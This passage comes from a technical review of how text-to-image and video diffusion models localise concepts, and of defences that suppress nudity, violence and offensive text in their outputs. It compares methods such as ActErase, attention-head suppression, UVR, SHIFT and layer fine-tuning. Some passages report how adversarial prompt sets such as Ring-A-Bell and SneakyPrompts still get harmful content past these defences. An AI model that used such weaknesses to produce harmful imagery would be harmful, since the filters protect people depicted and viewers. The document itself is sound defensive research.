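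Restricting the search to adjacent layers makes it feasible. SD-XL has 70 cross-attention layers (the 70 layers in the earlier study included other types), which gives 70 − 3 + 1 = 68 groups of three neighbours. Allowing any three layers would give 70 × 69 × 68 ÷ 6 = 54,740 combinations. At ten pictures per candidate, the restricted search needs 680 pictures, while testing every combination would need 547,400. For groups of five, there are 66 adjacent groups and about 12.1 million possible combinations. However, the restriction means LocoGen can miss a concept that two distant layers both supply.

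In SD-XL, three layers starting at layer 45 controlled style. Facts also depended on layers from 45 onwards, while objects such as Snoopy depended on five layers starting at layer 15. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the layers controlling style started at layer 8, and those controlling objects and facts started at layer 6. In DeepFloyd, the location varied with the individual prompt. The identity of the British monarch was located at layer 6 and that of the US president at layer 12, although both are facts about who holds an office.

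OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on pictures from the generator Midjourney, had the same locations as Stable Diffusion 1.5. The researchers take this as a sign that architecture matters more than training data. The evidence is weak, since fine-tuning changes an existing model and may leave its locations unchanged. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has a similar U-Net to version 1.5 but different locations for objects and facts.

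Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures generated with and without the altered prompts and confirmed the intended change in 92.58% of cases. Basu and colleagues also used the locations to edit weights with LocoEdit, which applies a formula like that of Diff-QuickFix to the key and value matrices of the located layers. LocoEdit worked in the Stable Diffusion models, OpenJourney and SD-XL, where it did better than editing all the layers. It failed in DeepFloyd, even though LocoGen had found locations there. The researchers attribute this to LocoEdit changing how the model treats the last token of the subject, while DeepFloyd's text encoder, T5, also puts information about the subject into later tokens, which the edit misses.

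The team also tried to narrow the location down to neurons. Switching off 50 or 100 of 1,280 neurons in the located layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 removed an artist's style. Switching off more neurons removed more of the style but also reduced image quality, probably because the same neurons help generate other content.

### When text and image share one stream

LocoGen depends on every cross-attention layer receiving the same text vectors. In a diffusion transformer with joint attention, each block changes the text vectors before passing them to the next, so one cannot simply insert a new prompt halfway through. In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) solved this problem with activation patching. They ran the model on two prompts and copied the keys and values that one layer computed from the second prompt's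 text tokens into the run on the first.

The team looked for the layers that produce the words in pictures, such as the word on a sign. Words suit a minimal pair because the two prompts can differ in a single word and character-recognition software can check the result. In SD-XL, layers 55 to 57 of the 70 cross-attention layers had the strongest effect. One layer of 22 had the strongest effect in DeepFloyd, as did one of 24 in Stable Diffusion 3, a diffusion transformer. In each model, the relevant matrices contain less than 1% of the weights.

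The scores measure separately how much of the old word disappeared and how much of the new word appeared. Different words share some letters by chance, so the figures here have a baseline subtracted. Patching removed 89% to 108% of the old word's score in the three models. The new word reached about 80% of the old word's original score in SD-XL and 75% in DeepFloyd, but only 33% in Stable Diffusion 3. The located layer in Stable Diffusion 3 is therefore almost completely necessary for writing the word in the prompt, but far from sufficient for writing a different one.

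The located layers also seem to be specialised. When Staniszewski and colleagues patched in a prompt with a different word and a different scene, the word changed but the scene stayed close to the original.

They used this to keep offensive words out of pictures. In 400 prompts that each asked for a harmful word, they replaced the word with a harmless one for the located layers only. In Stable Diffusion 3, the text in the resulting pictures had an average toxicity score of 0.018. Replacing the word for the whole model gave a slightly lower score of 0.015, but localisation better preserved the rest of the picture, with an average squared difference from the original of 72.6 instead of 98.6. The method depends on another system to recognise the harmful word and suggest a replacement.

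Written words may be unusually easy to locate. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (Zarei, Basu and colleagues, 2025) examines six categories of content in the diffusion transformers FLUX.1, PixArt-α and SANA. One category was safety-related, with prompts such as "a naked woman" and "a dead body covered in blood". The others were artists' styles, celebrities, copyrighted characters, landmarks and animals.

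They first ranked blocks by how much the words for a concept add to the image tokens through attention:

contribution = length of the sum over heads of (attention weight × value vector × output matrix)

This ranking is only correlational, so the researchers added a causal test. They gave the highest-ranked blocks a neutral prompt, for example replacing "The Batman walking through a desert" with "a character walking through a desert". For FLUX.1, they ran the model on both prompts and copied the text states from the neutral run into the chosen blocks.

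Concepts were concentrated in a narrow set of blocks in SANA and more spread out in PixArt-α. In FLUX.1, neutral prompts suppressed copyrighted characters, landmarks and celebrities more readily than animals. In PixArt-α, four blocks were enough to suppress the styles of about 80% of artists, but suppressing Van Gogh's style required around 12.

The term "localised" is used fairly loosely here. To compare models, Zarei and colleagues counted how often each block was among the top 40% for a concept, or about 23 of the 57 blocks in FLUX.1.

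In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) set to zero everything that block 18 of FLUX.1 adds to the image tokens. Block 18, counting from zero, is the last of the 19 blocks with separate text and image streams. Curly hair, facial expressions and seasons then no longer followed the prompt, and later blocks did not restore them.

In some positions, the vector that block 18 added was 120 to 160 times as long as the median, but removing the longest 1% of these vectors left the attribute in place. The size of an activation is therefore a poor guide to its importance. The evidence for both findings consists of example pictures, and the researchers describe these removals only for block 18, so zeroing a neighbouring block might have had the same effect.

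Butt and colleagues also found that the stages of a gradual change do not lie on a straight line in activation space. They generated the same person with five grades of hair, from straight to coily, and did the same for other attributes. The intermediate stages typically scored above 0.7 on a scale from 0, for a stage exactly in the direction from the first grade to the last, to 1, for a stage at a right angle to that direction. If violence behaves similarly, subtracting more and more of a fixed vector may not produce progressively milder versions of the same scene.

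### Content from a reference picture

Many newer generators also accept a reference picture, so unwanted content can enter without appearing in the prompt. In *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*, Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) studied how such content moves through FLUX.2, where text tokens, reference tokens and the tokens of the new picture share one attention operation.

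The experiment used pairs of edits with the same instruction but different reference pictures. The instruction never named the property under study. It might ask for an object "in this color", with a plain red picture in one run and a plain green one in the other. The researchers then copied the states of the text tokens from the first run into the second, and a language model judged whether the property had moved with them.

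| Text states copied | Colour transferred | Style transferred | Person's identity transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| All text tokens | 92.0% | 87.6% | 0.7% |
| Padding tokens only | 85.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| Words of the instruction only | 0.4% | 2.9% | 0.4% |

Padding tokens contain no words and only fill the text up to a fixed length, but FLUX.2 uses them to carry colour and style from the reference picture to the new one. An intervention that changed only the instruction tokens would miss this content.

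In a second experiment, Ge and colleagues blocked attention between groups of tokens. When text tokens could not attend to the reference picture, the new picture lost the reference colour in 86.2% of cases and the style in 97.3%. When the new picture's own tokens could not attend to the reference, the figures were 13.4% and 16.4%. The person's identity depended more on this direct route and was lost in 76.7% of cases when the researchers blocked it. They say that blocking the text route barely affected identity, but it was lost in 45.6% of cases. Unless edits with no blocking lose identity about as often, the text tokens must help preserve it.

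Style had reached the text tokens by the eighth block with separate streams, but colour reached them only by the tenth of the later, single-stream blocks. None of the properties was harmful, but the separate route for identity matters for safety because fake sexual pictures of real people depend on both likeness and nudity, which may take different paths through the model.

### Generators that work from coarse to fine

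Some newer image generators are autoregressive, like language models, instead of using diffusion. They predict an output in stages and base each stage on the earlier ones. In *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a type that starts with a very coarse version of the whole picture and adds detail at successively finer scales. Their experiments used ten scales. A location in such a model consists of a layer, a scale and a position in the picture.

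The researchers' method, LoCo, scores every such location by how much information it takes from the words for a concept, much as Zarei and colleagues did for blocks. It then gives a neutral prompt to the highest-scoring 5% of locations. The researchers' prompts cover 1,467 concepts in ten categories, including nudity and other safety-related content, weapons and drugs.

Jiang and colleagues compared the chosen locations with two controls. The table gives CLIP-Scores for the generator Infinity, averaged over 500 prompts. A good intervention lowers the concept's score and leaves the background's score unchanged.

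| Locations that received the neutral prompt | Concept | Background |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| Highest-scoring 5% | 0.185 | 0.311 |
| Random 5% | 0.252 | 0.264 |
| Lowest-scoring 5% | 0.282 | 0.311 |

This is good evidence that the chosen locations matter more than others. Oddly, the random choice did a lot of damage to the background, even though the neutral prompt describes the same background. Mixing two prompts at scattered positions may itself disturb the picture.

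For nudity, the chosen locations overlapped by 87.5% between random starts and by 81.4% between prompts, but by only 5.2% with those chosen for other concepts. The researchers report that 94.7% of the concept's signal is in the first two scales, before the model adds fine detail. These scales contain few positions, so most of the chosen 5% probably lie in later ones. The low overlap with other concepts is therefore weak evidence about the first two scales, where different concepts could still share locations.

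The team tested whether intervening at these locations works as a defence, using 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. In Infinity, giving the chosen locations a neutral prompt cut nudity detections from 211 to 55 and violence detections from 1,282 to 251. The swap also made pictures from ordinary captions worse. With the nudity defence, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, rose from 29.3 to 52.4 (lower is better). This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that the swap fully preserves the scene.

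Fine-tuning the model only at the chosen locations left 75 detections of nudity and an FID of 29.9, compared with 82 and 30.1 for fine-tuning the whole model. Localisation therefore made little difference to the result, but it cut training time from 35 minutes to six.

### Harmful concepts and harmless ones

Only two of these seven studies looked for the location of harmful visual content. A third tested a harmful use of a location found with harmless examples.

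| Study | Content used to find locations | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues, 2023 | Objects, styles, colours, actions | None |
| Basu and colleagues, 2024 | Objects, styles, facts | None |
| Staniszewski and colleagues | Written words | Offensive words, in a later test |
| Zarei and colleagues | Six categories | Nudity and gore |
| Butt and colleagues | Gradual attributes, such as age and season | None |
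| Ge and colleagues | Colour, style, scene, identity | None |
| Jiang and colleagues | Ten categories | Nudity, violence, weapons, drugs |

The studies of harmless content show that a generator can depend on a few layers for a concept, and that these layers differ between models and between concepts. In SD-XL, for example, style and objects are 30 layers apart, and in DeepFloyd, two facts about heads of state are in different places. The location of one concept is therefore a poor guide to the location of another, so nobody can infer from these studies where a model forms the concept of violence.

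A harmful concept may not have its own location in the model. The layers that generate an insult on a sign also generate "Love" on a book cover. Staniszewski and colleagues could use these layers to replace offensive words because the harm was entirely in the choice of word. Blood may similarly depend on layers that generate any red liquid. If so, disabling those layers would also affect images of spilled wine.

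The two studies that included harmful content support the narrower conclusion that the model needs certain blocks or positions to get that content from the prompt into the picture. When those locations receive a neutral prompt, the harmful content tends to disappear. Neither study describes the reverse test, in which only those locations receive the harmful prompt, so it is unclear whether they are enough to produce harmful content.

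The choice of neutral prompt also matters. For safety-related concepts, Jiang and colleagues use "a person" as the neutral prompt, so replacing "a topless woman" removes the sex as well as the nudity. Some of the locations found for nudity may therefore be where the model represents women. Comparing "a topless woman" with "a woman in a coat" would separate the two concepts better.

Both studies also rank locations by following the words that name the concept. This works for "a dead body covered in blood", but not for the prompts Zhang and colleagues describe, which have no single word to follow because their words are harmless individually and risky only in combination. To trace such a prompt, a researcher would have to start from the harmful picture and patch states without knowing which words produced it.

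## Ways of neutralising a harmful concept in image generators

Giving some layers or positions a neutral prompt can remove harmful content, but someone must first notice the harmful words and write a replacement. Researchers have therefore built defences that are prepared once for each concept, from its name or a few examples, and then left in place. Some change activations or attention during generation, while others, such as the closed-form edits by Basu and colleagues, change the model's weights.

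### Replacing activations with harmless ones

The most direct way to turn activation patching into a defence is to keep the patch in place during normal use. *ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) does this in Stable Diffusion 1.5 by copying values from harmless runs into the MLPs throughout the U-Net at every denoising step.

They start with ten captions that contain the concept, written by the language model GPT-4, and a harmless rewrite of each. They run the generator on both versions and give every MLP value an importance score, based on its size and on the weights it meets. A mask then selects the values to replace:

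mask = 1 if harmless importance ≥ τ and harmful importance > harmless importance, otherwise 0

patched activation = mask × average harmless activation + (1 − mask) × current activation

The average covers all denoising steps, so the same harmless values go in at the first step and the last.

The researchers tested the method on the 4,703 prompts of I2P, a benchmark for inappropriate pictures. NudeNet found 665 exposed body parts in the original model's pictures and six in the patched model's. On 30,000 ordinary captions, the FID changed little, from 17.00 to 16.65, and the CLIP-Score fell from 31.38 to 30.42, so the pictures matched their captions slightly less well.

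The mask is essential because without it the FID rose to 84.57, although the nudity disappeared completely. The useful range of τ is narrow, since raising it from 0.01 to 0.03 increased the FID from 16.65 to 55.09. The paper says that a higher τ replaces more values, but in the printed formula it would replace fewer, so τ probably sets the share of values that count as important.

Sun and colleagues also tried patching the cross-attention layers, which left 206 detections instead of six. However, they used the same settings in both locations, and Wang and Veitch showed in their truthfulness experiment why a fair comparison must use the best intervention for each location.

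The captions in each pair differ in much more than the harmful concept. The researchers told GPT-4 to write a "very positive" version of the original, which may even contradict it, so the mask can pick up any difference in mood or subject. This might explain some of the damage to other concepts. In a test with ten kinds of object, the researchers erased one at a time and used a classifier to check for the others. After they erased the cassette player, the classifier recognised the other nine objects only 38.5% as often as before. In the best case, the figure was 85%.

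To erase several concepts, the method combines their masks and averages the harmless values where masks overlap. With violence, self-harm, sexual content and shocking images erased together, a classifier flagged between 3.1% and 9.1% of pictures, depending on the category, compared with 35.5% to 54.5% for an undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4. However, Sun and colleagues noticed that the model had almost stopped drawing people. A picture without people can hardly show nudity or self-harm, so the low figures are partly due to the model losing the much broader concept of people.

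### Reducing attention to risky words

A word in the prompt can influence a FLUX.1 picture through any of the model's 1,368 attention heads. Zhang and colleagues measure how strongly each head connects the picture to a given word:

sensitivity = average attention from image tokens to the word, over the 5% of image tokens that attend to it most

Only the top 5% of image tokens are used because an object usually fills a small part of the picture. Across 1,500 prompts about 100 kinds of object, 5% of the attention heads accounted for 78.2% of the total sensitivity. For the word "nude", the most sensitive heads were mainly in blocks 6 to 27.

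This score is correlational, since a head can attend strongly to a word without affecting the image. The causal test is to set the attention from image tokens to "nude" to zero in selected heads. Doing this in the most sensitive 5%, about 68 heads, removed the nudity. Doing it in the least sensitive 99% did not, so the remaining 14 or so heads were enough to produce it. The evidence for both results consists of example pictures, with no success rate over many prompts.

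The defence uses the scores to decide which words to suppress. A token's sensitivities across all heads form a vector of 1,368 numbers, which the method compares with stored vectors for risky concepts and for 100 harmless objects:

risk score = similarity to the nearest risky concept − β × similarity to the nearest harmless object

new attention logit = old attention logit − 50 × risk score, if the risk score is positive

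An attention logit is the raw score that an attention head converts into an attention weight. β is normally one but is lower in heads that respond more to the risky concept than to harmless objects, so the defence intervenes in those heads on weaker evidence.

In an invented example, a word has a similarity of 0.80 to nudity and 0.78 to the nearest harmless object, with β equal to one. The risk score is 0.02 and the logit falls by 1, which multiplies the word's attention weight by about 0.37 before the head rescales its weights to sum to one. A risk score of 0.10 would multiply the weight by less than 0.01. The method lowers logits only in the early and middle denoising steps, when the vectors distinguish concepts best.

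On 100 explicitly sexual prompts, the defence reduced sexual content in FLUX.1[dev] to 45.9% of its original amount. The best of six other methods, EraseAnything, which fine-tunes the model, left 61.3%. On Qwen-Image, another diffusion transformer, the defence left 38.0%. These percentages evidently count detected body parts, not pictures, since the figures for individual parts add up to the totals. Without bellies, armpits and feet, about 39% of the detections remain in FLUX.1[dev] and 27% in Qwen-Image, so the improvement does not depend on covering these less sensitive parts.

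Three people also rated the FLUX.1[dev] pictures from 1 to 5 for how sexual they were. The average fell from 3.70 to 2.39, a clear reduction but well short of removal. When blood, horror, weapons and drugs were suppressed together, 22.7% to 52.3% of the risky pictures remained.

When Zhang and colleagues raised the multiplier from 50 to 300, the method removed more of the sexual content, leaving only 29.7%, but ordinary pictures got somewhat worse. With the same multiplier but β fixed at one, 56.8% remained. This comparison is better evidence for the value of the head scores than the example pictures are, because it is based on a count.

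The defence is weaker against prompts designed to get around it. It left between 28.3% and 69.2% of the sexual content on four collections of such prompts. It did worst on Ring-A-Bell, whose prompts typically contain many explicit words. A simple list of forbidden words left only 32.2% of the sexual content on Ring-A-Bell but was almost useless on the other three collections, so the two defences would complement each other.

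### Finding the unsafe part of the picture

Suppressing words does not help when the harmful content comes from an uploaded picture. In *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore look for harmful content in the picture the model is generating, using a defence they call the Unified Visual Safety Regulator (UVR).

To prepare it, they generate two unsafe pictures, mark the unsafe regions, and store the attention outputs there as "anchors". During generation, UVR compares every position in the new picture with the anchors:

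a position is unsafe if the average of (attention output · anchor) ÷ √D is at least τ

*D* is the length of the vectors. UVR keeps the main connected regions and expands them slightly. It then weakens the attention from those positions to the prompt and to any reference picture, and in the first few steps it also mixes in noise:

new output = (1 − α) × output with weakened attention + α × random noise

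UVR reduced the number of FLUX.1[dev] pictures containing nudity from 207 to 40 on 854 sexual prompts, and from 449 to 97 on 1,039 adversarial prompts. When the same two sets of prompts supplied unsafe reference pictures for FLUX.1 Kontext, a version that edits pictures, the numbers fell from 175 to 46 and from 402 to 151.

The paper's headline figure for image generation is an erasure rate of 91%, which matches the share of adversarial prompts that produced no nudity with UVR switched on. This figure is easy to misread because the undefended model already scores 57% on that measure. UVR removed 78% of the unsafe pictures, which is still a good result.

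An ablation test casts doubt on the explanation in the paper's subtitle, "Restricting Unsafe Information Flows". The adversarial prompts produced nudity in 43.2% of cases with no defence, 39.4% with UVR but without its added noise, and 9.3% with all of UVR. So in text-to-image generation, most of the protection depends on partly overwriting the unsafe region with noise. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the noise matters more than the weakened attention in this setting, and that the reverse is true in editing.

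This may be partly because UVR weakens attention by multiplying the attention logits by a factor below one, which lowers positive logits but raises negative ones towards zero. Attention to some parts of the prompt could therefore increase.

Azam, Rahmani and Akhtar (2026), in *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, adjust the attention weights of the whole network. They first train a classifier on attention patterns from safe and unsafe examples. At each denoising step, they then search for new attention weights that keep this sum low:

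distance from a safe reference pattern + λ × overlap with the unsafe pattern + (1/η) × divergence from the original attention

λ sets the strength of the defence and η limits how far the weights can move. After five small adjustments, the model repeats the denoising step with the new weights.

A difficult test of this defence used FLUX.1[dev] with an adapter, a small set of added weights trained to produce explicit pictures. On I2P, the share of pictures with nudity fell from 56.3% to 39.6%. On SneakyPrompts, a set of adversarial prompts, it fell only from 81.5% to 70.5%. A vision-language model rated just 8.1% of the same I2P pictures unsafe before the defence and 1.7% after it. The two judges' scores differ by far more than the defence changes either one, so the choice of judge largely determines how serious the remaining problem looks.

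The unsafe pattern is correlational, like any probe. Changing the attention reduces nudity, but the search also pulls the attention towards a safe reference, and the main results do not separate the effect of this pull from that of the unsafe pattern. Like other defences that run alongside the model, this one mainly suits hosted services, specifically those that let customers upload adapters.

### Subtracting directions and features

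The steering method SHIFT, by Konovalova and colleagues, subtracts a fixed direction from the text tokens' activations in FLUX.1. For nudity, they ran the model on 135 pairs of prompts with and without the concept, averaged the difference in activations at each token position, and scaled each result to length one. During generation:

new activation = activation − strength × direction

strength = base strength × p ÷ (1 − p) × similarity between prompt and concept

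Here *p* is a small classifier's confidence that the concept is present in the current activations. A confidence of 0.1 multiplies the strength by 0.11, and a confidence of 0.8 multiplies it by 4, up to a fixed limit. (The paper's formula also contains a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) If the prompt is unrelated to the concept, the similarity is zero and the activation does not change. A disguised prompt could also have a low similarity, which would weaken the defence. The researchers found that they could leave out the similarity check when suppressing a single concept.

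On I2P, SHIFT reduced the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected in FLUX.1[schnell] pictures from 612 to 105. The best fine-tuning method left more than three times as many as SHIFT. Scores for ordinary pictures hardly changed. One direction, computed at the first denoising step, worked about as well as a separate direction for every step, and directions from FLUX.1[schnell] also worked in FLUX.1[dev]. The concept therefore seems to have a fairly stable representation in the text tokens, even though Butt and colleagues found that gradual attributes follow curved paths.

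A direction computed from prompt pairs contains everything that differs between the prompts. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features, could allow a more selective edit:

activation ≈ constant + sum of (feature strength × feature direction)

A researcher looks for features that are active when the concept is present and seldom otherwise, and subtracts only their contribution:

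new activation = activation − sum over the chosen features of (feature strength × feature direction)

The autoencoder computes feature strengths separately for each activation, so the edit subtracts nothing where the chosen features are inactive. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) applies this approach to diffusion models, using an autoencoder trained on activations from many denoising steps.

The approach can fail in several ways. It selects features by correlation, based on when they are active, so a feature that responds to nudity may have little effect on the picture. A feature that does affect the picture may also help to draw swimmers or classical statues. The autoencoder also only approximates the activation, so any part of the concept that its features miss will stay in the model's activations.

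### Editing only at some denoising steps

A defence could also limit its side effects by acting only while the harmful content is forming. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024) try this in *Towards Safe Concept Transfer of Multi-Modal Diffusion via Causal Representation Editing*. They use Kosmos-G, which combines Stable Diffusion with a language model that reads text and pictures. In their scenario, a user uploads a picture of a forbidden object or in a forbidden style and asks the model to reuse that object or style.

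The researchers keep an example of each forbidden concept. In every cross-attention layer, they compute one output from the user's request, *A*, and another from the forbidden example, *B*. They then remove the part of *A* that lies along *B*:

edited output = A − (A · B ÷ |B|²) × B

If *A* is (3, 4) and *B* is (2, 0), then A · B is 6 and |B|² is 4, so the edit subtracts 1.5 × (2, 0) = (3, 0) and leaves (0, 4). For several concepts, the formula subtracts the sum of the individual edits, which is exact only if the concepts' directions are at right angles. If two concepts both lie along (2, 0), the formula subtracts (3, 0) twice and gives (−3, 4), which is as far from neutral as the original (3, 4) but on the opposite side.

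A classifier checks the uploaded picture first, and the edit runs only if it finds a forbidden concept. To choose the denoising steps, Dong and colleagues search for what they call the causal period:

1. Edit at every step and record the classifier's confidence that the finished picture contains the concept.
2. Leave out the edit at the first step, then at the first two, and so on, until the confidence changes by more than a threshold. The causal period starts there.
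3. Do the same from the last step backwards to find where the period ends.

The number of tests grows in proportion to the number of steps. Testing every combination of 50 steps would take about 10¹⁵ runs.

The search finds the steps at which this particular edit is needed. The model could form the concept at different steps, because a later edit might remove something that formed earlier. The search also assumes that the steps form a single unbroken period. In the experiments, the threshold was zero, so a tiny random change in confidence could stop the search early and make the period longer than necessary. Even so, limiting the edit to this period cut the editing work by nearly half. Generating 100 pictures took 246 seconds with the defence and 226 without.

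Without the defence, a classifier recognised the forbidden object in an average of 36.3% of pictures across ten kinds of object. The defence reduced this to zero for all ten. For four artistic styles, it reduced the average from 32.6% to 2.1%. The result for Disney's style depended on the classifier used, with one still recognising the style in 11.4% of pictures and another in 1.3%.

Dong and colleagues also report that handling all four styles together changed the results by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. But each uploaded picture had only one of the styles, and a classifier selected the matching edit, so the experiment tests whether the system can choose the right edit from four, not what happens when several edits run together. The researchers name the classifier's accuracy as a main weakness, since a mistake could make the system edit a harmless request.

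### Retraining only the layers that write words

Staniszewski and colleagues kept offensive words out of pictures by giving a different prompt to the layers that produce writing in the image. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes the same layers, so nobody has to recognise the offensive word each time.

The researchers paired 437 offensive words with harmless alternatives and kept 100 of the pairs for testing. For each training prompt, they generated a picture with the offensive word and an almost identical one with the harmless word, reusing stored activations so that only the writing changed. The model then received a noisy version of the offensive picture, together with the offensive prompt, and training pushed its prediction towards the harmless picture:

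loss = |w × (predicted picture − harmless picture)|²

The weight *w* depends on the denoising step and emphasises the steps in which writing becomes clear.

Kumar and colleagues scored the results by using character-recognition software to read the text in each picture, then counting how many letters they would have to change to turn the closest piece of text into the requested word. In Stable Diffusion 3, this number rose by 3.63 for offensive words. When they trained all the joint attention layers in the same way, it rose by only 0.49.

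This is one of the clearest cases in which localisation improved a defence. The best possible training of all layers could do at least as well, because those layers include the located ones, so the result shows that the located layers are much easier to train for this purpose.

The rendering of harmless words also got worse, with a rise of 2.07. In a user study, the share of offensive words that people recognised fell from 78.7% to 26.6%, but the share of harmless words they could read also fell, from 83.4% to 55.4%. A shop that wanted a picture of a sign would find that drop in legibility unacceptable. The drop may be because the loss function uses only offensive prompts, so it does not directly reward the model for spelling ordinary words correctly.

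### Comparing the defences

The table gives each defence's results on its own test. "Together" means the researchers prepared the defence for all the listed concepts at once.

| Defence and generator | Harm before → after | Ordinary pictures, before → after | Time per picture | Concepts together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 665 → 6 exposed body parts | CLIP-Score 31.38 → 30.42 | 0.8 s with the defence | Ten objects, or four kinds of harmful content |
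| Zhang and colleagues, FLUX.1[dev] | 100% → 45.9% of exposed body parts | CLIP-Score 30.96 → 30.84 | 5.8 → 8.2 s | Four kinds of harmful content |
| Yang and colleagues, FLUX.1[dev] | 207 → 40 pictures with nudity | CLIP-Score 31.31 → 31.32 | 19 → 25 s, or 21 s for safe pictures | One |
| Dong and colleagues, Kosmos-G | 36.3% → 0% of pictures with the forbidden object | No edit unless the classifier finds a forbidden concept | 2.3 → 2.5 s | Four styles |
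| Kumar and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 3 | 78.7% → 26.6% of offensive words recognised | 83.4% → 55.4% of harmless words readable | No added step | Offensive words in general |

The methods add time at different stages. Sun and colleagues' method takes about five minutes to prepare a concept. Kumar and colleagues have to build a dataset and train their model, but it then runs at its original speed. The defences that adjust attention slow down the generation of every picture. The timings come from different computers, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

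Quality scores need the same care. Sun and colleagues calculate the FID against real photographs, whereas Zhang and colleagues calculate it against the same model's pictures without the defence, so their values of 16.65 and 22.16 measure different things. The CLIP-Score can miss serious damage. In Sun and colleagues' test, it was only 0.37 lower with ten objects erased than with one, although they had found large losses in unrelated objects after erasing just one.

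The harm figures cannot be ranked against each other either. Four of the papers compare their defence with ESD, an older method that fine-tunes a generator to avoid a concept, and ESD's results vary widely between tests. In Sun and colleagues' test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, ESD left 18% of the exposed body parts. On FLUX.1[dev], it left 23% of the pictures with nudity in Yang and colleagues' test but 95% of the exposed body parts in Zhang and colleagues' test. In Azam and colleagues' test with the explicit adapter, 59.4% of pictures contained nudity with ESD, compared with 56.3% without it.

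## What is known about where video generators form their content

A good defence for video would change the states that produce a punch without changing the people or the room. The direct way to find those states is activation patching, which means running a video generator on a violent prompt and a matched harmless one and copying activations between the runs. Searches of the literature up to December 2026 found no study that does this for any kind of harm. Something close may exist, since *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) cites SafeCA, a defence whose title mentions localising cross-attention, and a paper on unlearning motion concepts. The experiments described below either intervene on harmless content, such as the path of a ball, or read or erase harmful content without patching.

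### Swapping one layer between two runs

In *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) come closest to applying ordinary activation patching to a video generator. They studied how these models solve visual puzzles such as mazes, mainly using a 40-layer version of Wan 2.2 with extra training on such puzzles.

For the swap, the researchers used a simple task in which the model has to pick out a target object on a blank background. They stored each layer's state for two versions of the task with different objects, for example a cat and a bicycle. They then reran one version with a single layer's state taken from the other, in the first denoising step only, and checked whether the model now picked the other object.

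The experiment covered ten pairs of objects with five random starts each. Swaps in early layers seldom changed the choice, swaps in the middle layers often reversed it, and the effect weakened again towards the last layers. Swapping a single layer somewhere between about 15 and 35 was enough to reverse the choice.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the middle layers determine the outcome. But early swaps could also fail because Wan supplies the prompt to every layer through cross-attention. If the two versions had different prompts, the layers after the swap could restore the original target. The weak effect of late swaps is harder to explain. Replacing the whole output of the last layer would give exactly the other run's prediction for that step, so it should work at least as well as a swap at any earlier layer. The swap probably covered less than the full state. If so, the peak in the middle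 layers shows where this particular replacement had the most influence.

A second experiment provides some evidence that the middle layers matter. Averaging the states from three random starts during the first step raised the score on a set of puzzles from 0.685 to 0.716 when applied to layers 20 to 29, but only to 0.688 when applied to layers 0 to 9. However, the score also varied with the number of random starts, from 0.675 with six to 0.729 with four, so the difference between layers may be partly chance.

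The team also compared two ways of adding noise. Replacing all frames with noise at one denoising step cut the score from 0.685 to below 0.3, while replacing one frame with noise at every step did much less damage. They infer that the model's answer develops over denoising steps and not from frame to frame. The comparison is uneven, because noise in all frames destroys everything the model has produced so far, whereas noise in a single frame leaves its neighbours intact. The results do show that a bidirectional generator can often rebuild one damaged frame from the others, so a harmful event may still appear after an intervention on a single time position.

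One of their tools would be useful for tracing harm. At any step, one can compute the model's current guess at the finished video and decode it:

current guess = noisy latent − noise level × predicted velocity

In 72% of 200 examples, the early guesses contained several possible solutions at once, such as two routes through a maze. For a violent clip, the same calculation could show the step where the blow first appears.

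### Attention heads and the path of a ball

In *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that determine how an object moves. They studied the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1, mainly with one prompt, in which a basketball falls onto a wooden floor and bounces. Early in denoising, attention to the word "basketball" covered several possible positions in each frame, but by about step 5 of 50 it had settled on one path.

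For each cross-attention head, the researchers measured how closely its attention followed the ball's final path. They also used attribution patching to estimate how much the head contributed to this quantity:

sum over positions on the path of (predicted velocity · change in velocity due to the prompt)

They then set groups of heads to zero and watched the resulting videos.

| Attention follows the path | Estimated contribution | Result of switching the heads off |
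|---|---|---|
| Yes | High | The path collapsed |
| Yes | Low | The ball started slightly elsewhere, but its path stayed the same |
| No | High | No change in shape or path |
| No | Low | The ball stopped moving, but not if the heads in layers 0 and 1 stayed on |

Neither measure alone was enough to identify the heads that control the movement. The evidence consists of example videos, although Li and colleagues report that the grouping held for most other prompts and random starts they tried. They made the exception for layers 0 and 1 after seeing the first result. A single bouncing ball is also much simpler than a fight, in which several bodies move and touch.

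Their analysis suggests that frames affect each other partly through self-attention. Many heads connect a position mainly with the same position in other frames, so once the ball's position has settled in a few frames, the others tend to follow. In one failed clip, the ball hung in the air because a frame that settled early had pulled the ball in a later frame towards the same position. Weakening this tendency in the first five steps raised the model's physical-commonsense score from 29.45% to 39.94% on a benchmark of 343 prompts.

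These results give reason for caution about studies that classify heads by their attention maps alone. *Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads* (2026) uses these maps to distinguish temporal heads, which connect frames, from spatial heads, which work within a frame. The temporal heads track movement more accurately, but so did the heads that Li and colleagues switched off without changing the ball's path. *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (2026) followed every temporal head through nine training runs of the generator Open-Sora and found that only a minority specialised. It recommends that future interventions be robust to motion confounds. A head that affects how much everything moves could otherwise be mistaken for one that controls a particular action.

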